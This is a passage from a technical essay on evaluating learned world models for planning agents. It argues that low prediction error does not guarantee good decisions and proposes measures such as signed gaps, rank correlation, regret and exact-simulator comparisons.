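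An absolute error also hides whether the model overestimates or underestimates, which matters because search favours only overestimates. Chang and colleagues measured signed errors in the value functions and found that overestimation did track harm from search, as with MR.Q when it used a planner. The two findings may be compatible, because the unroll errors listed for MR.Q appear to come from the version without a planner, and the overestimation arose only after the planner began choosing MR.Q's actions.

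Average overestimation is associated with worse decisions, even though a uniform overestimate is harmless. This is probably because the overestimation caused by search varies between actions. It is largest for actions that are rare in the training data, and a search can move towards those actions. A high average can therefore be a sign of errors that also change how actions are ranked.

### Many plans from one state

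A more direct test restores one simulator state many times and runs a different action sequence each time. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. The world models they tested, like those Tian and colleagues tested, score a sequence by how close its predicted final latent is to the latent of a goal image.

With K sequences from the same state, let $p_j$ be the predicted final latent of sequence j, $z_j$ the encoding of the state it really reached, and $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ the averages over all K. The mean squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

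$$\frac1K\sum_j\|p_j-z_j\|^2=\|\bar p-\bar z\|^2+\frac1K\sum_j\big\|(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\|^2.$$

The first part is an error shared by all the sequences. The second is the error in how their outcomes differ from one another.

Even if a model makes the same error in every plan's predicted state, it can rank the plans in the wrong order. Suppose one plan would leave a block 3 units to the right of its target and another would leave it 2 units to the left, so the second is better. If the model predicts both positions 1 unit too far left, they appear 2 units to the right and 3 to the left, and the planner picks the first plan. An equally large shared error at right angles to this line would not change the order. A shared error could also reorder plans in a TD-MPC agent, because a value head can respond differently to the same shift in two latents.

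Min and colleagues used 256 starting states for each of four tasks and 300 action sequences per state. They tested four world models on each task, and the shared error was the larger part in fourteen of the sixteen model-task combinations. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time and checked how well the corrected scores ranked the sequences by their physical distance from the goal.

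In six of those fourteen combinations, correcting the smaller part improved the ranking more and also led to better top-30 sequences. For the world model PreJEPA on the Reacher task, correcting the smaller part gave a rank correlation 0.29 higher than correcting the shared error did, even though it left much more prediction error. Correcting the shared error didn't give clearly better choices in any of the sixteen. But in a separate experiment with another world model, LeWM, the average of the best-scoring sequences was executed, and correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Which error matters more for decisions therefore depends on the set-up and can't be determined from the size of the errors alone.

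Prediction error can also fall because the latents have lost information. When Min and colleagues removed the training term that keeps LeWM's latents spread out, the prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task. A value head that gave every latent the same value would similarly shrink the measured gap, because the end values would match perfectly, but the planner could then rank plans only by their first three rewards.

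### Rank correlation and regret

To find the source of the ranking errors, Min and colleagues ranked the same sequences by the predicted final latent and by the encoding of the real final state. For LeWM, the table gives each ranking's rank correlation with physical distance from the goal, averaged over 64 starting states per task.

| Task | Score from the predicted state | Score from the real state |
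|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The two columns correspond to ranking by planned return and by simulator reference. On Reacher, almost all of the ranking errors come from predicting the wrong state. On Cube, even the real final state gives a useless ranking, because distance between latents doesn't reflect where the cube is. Perfect predictions would reduce the measured gap on Cube to zero but leave the choices close to random.

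In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a task in which a disc can push several small objects. So little of the image changes from step to step that LeWM's encoder learned to ignore the effects of actions. They fixed this by adding a training objective in which a small network recovers the action from two successive latents.

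For each of 30 scenes, they drew 64 action sequences from the planner's first round, scored them with the planning cost and ran them in the simulator. When the goal was to move the disc to a coloured zone, the rank correlation between cost and outcome was 0.84 for the repaired model and −0.02 for the original. Planning succeeded in 99% of trials with the repaired model and 0.7% with the original. When the disc had to push an object, the correlation was only 0.12 even for the repaired model. The sampled sequences moved the object by a median of 2.6 pixels, so there was little difference between outcomes to rank.

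A higher rank correlation doesn't guarantee better planning either. Training only the encoder gave a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the full repair, but solved 29% of all trials instead of 37%. This may be because Strohm and colleagues measured the ranking on first-round candidates. By the end of a search, the candidates are much more alike, and Tian and colleagues found that model error then affects their order more. Min and colleagues took their sequences from the last round, so their correlations aren't directly comparable with those of Strohm and colleagues.

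Rank correlation also gives every position equal weight, whereas the planner mainly uses the top of the list. Suppose a model orders 63 of 64 plans correctly but puts the worst plan first. The rank correlation is still 0.91, although a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan would choose the worst one.

Regret measures that mistake directly. Min and colleagues define it for a fixed pool of action sequences as the physical error of the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, minus the smallest physical error in the pool. They used it to compare training objectives, with four candidate sequences from each of 1,024 starting states per task. Some objectives made the predicted differences between actions more accurate, but their effect on regret was unclear. The researchers then ran a follow-up on PushT with 2,048 new starting states, registering their expected results in advance. The accuracy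 advantage on long rollouts reappeared, but the difference in regret was again too small to establish.

Success in complete episodes was equally hard to improve. On Reacher, one objective reduced the error in predicted differences by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to +3.5). Decisions therefore still have to be measured directly, even when a more relevant prediction error is available.

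### What remains when the dynamics are exact

A planner with no model error can still make poor decisions, because it may never consider a good plan. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states. In each state, one of A actions moves the agent forward and all others lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A planner that samples m random sequences of n actions finds one that avoids the dead end with probability

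$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m.$$

With ten actions and 1,000 samples, this probability is 0.63 for three steps, 0.095 for four and about $10^{-7}$ for ten. The dynamics and the value function are exact in all three cases.

When the search fails, every sampled plan has a predicted return of zero and a true return of zero, so the gap is zero even though the agent earns none of the available return. Regret within the sampled pool is also zero, because no sampled plan earns more than the chosen one. Comparing the ten next actions by their values would solve the problem immediately. The TD-MPC agents have some protection because the policy network proposes some of their candidates, but a longer horizon still gives the search more possible plans to cover.

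The score can also be unsuitable. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, planning with five-step rollouts in the exact simulator had only a 41% success rate on targets twenty steps away. The learned model's rate was 40%, so removing all of its prediction error would have barely raised the success rate. Making the predictor up to 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance over which it could guide the planner.

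One study measured how far ahead a model could reliably rank actions, rather than how large its prediction error was. At points along an expert demonstration, it compared the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives and counted how many alternatives the model scored better than the expert's actions. With five-step rollouts, the most consistent model kept this share at or below 10% only for targets up to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Letting the model predict all the way to the target extended the reliable range to at least twenty steps, despite the additional prediction error. For distant goals, this raised success from 30% to 47%, and using expert subgoals five steps ahead raised it to 76%. A shorter rollout may therefore lead to worse decisions even when its prediction error is smaller.

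More accurate dynamics can make a large difference in other tasks. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planners that push a T-shaped block onto a target. They ran the same search with a learned model and with the exact simulator on 64 tasks, and varied how many actions the planner executed before searching again.

| Actions between searches | Tasks solved, learned model | Tasks solved, exact simulator |
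|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 60 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 51 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 43 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 42 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 24 |

The learned-model figures are averages over ten training runs. Model error mattered when the planner searched before every action, since using exact dynamics instead of the learned model nearly doubled the number of solved tasks. But the planner with exact dynamics also solved 18 fewer tasks when it searched only every four actions, even though it had no prediction errors to correct. Frequent replanning evidently helps in other ways too, since each new search can find a better plan and look further ahead.

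More search per plan had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of search rounds from two to eight, the learned-model planner that searched every four actions solved 34.2 tasks, about as many as the one that searched before every action, with roughly the same computation. An improvement from replanning therefore doesn't show how large the model's errors were.

They also made the table more slippery without retraining the model. With the smallest change, the learned-model planner fell from 33.7 solved tasks to 23, while the exact planner fell only from 60 to 55, so most of the learned-model planner's loss came from the model. With larger changes, the exact planner failed too, solving as few as 3 tasks, because its candidate plans and horizon suited a block that stops when released, not one that keeps sliding.

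### Measures to report beside the mean gap

Evaluations should report the mean gap with its sign, alongside the same gap for the policy network's actions, so that the difference between the two can be compared with the predicted advantage. The plan's advantage in the simulator is the most direct check on the decision, and the cross-scoring by Evers and colleagues already provides it. Evaluations should also report the share of states in which the plan does worse than the policy network, because a few large gains can hide many small losses in an average.

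Measuring regret and rank correlation requires running rejected plans as well. For the walker, 64 candidates with three actions each take 384 simulator steps per starting state, or about 197,000 for 512 states. An experimenter should draw candidates separately from the first and last rounds of the search, because the ranking may be much less accurate at the end. Regret deserves more weight than rank correlation because it depends on the plan the planner would choose.

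Like the measured gap, regret computed from the simulator reference can be wrong when the value head misjudges a plan's end state. If the value head overrates the end state of the candidate with the highest reference, the estimated regret can be too high. To check this, one can run three plans from each state in the simulator and let the policy network act from the end of each plan until the episode ends. The three plans are the planner's choice, the candidate with the highest reference and the policy network's own actions. For 64 states, this takes about 192,000 simulator steps.

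Running MPPI with the simulator in place of the learned dynamics and reward models, while keeping the value head, horizon and search settings the same, shows how much a better model could improve the episode score. At TD-MPC2's settings, this takes about 18,000 simulator steps per decision and 9 million per episode, so it is practical only for a few episodes. If the score barely improves, reducing the measured gap further is unlikely to help that agent, and changes to the value head, horizon or search are more promising.
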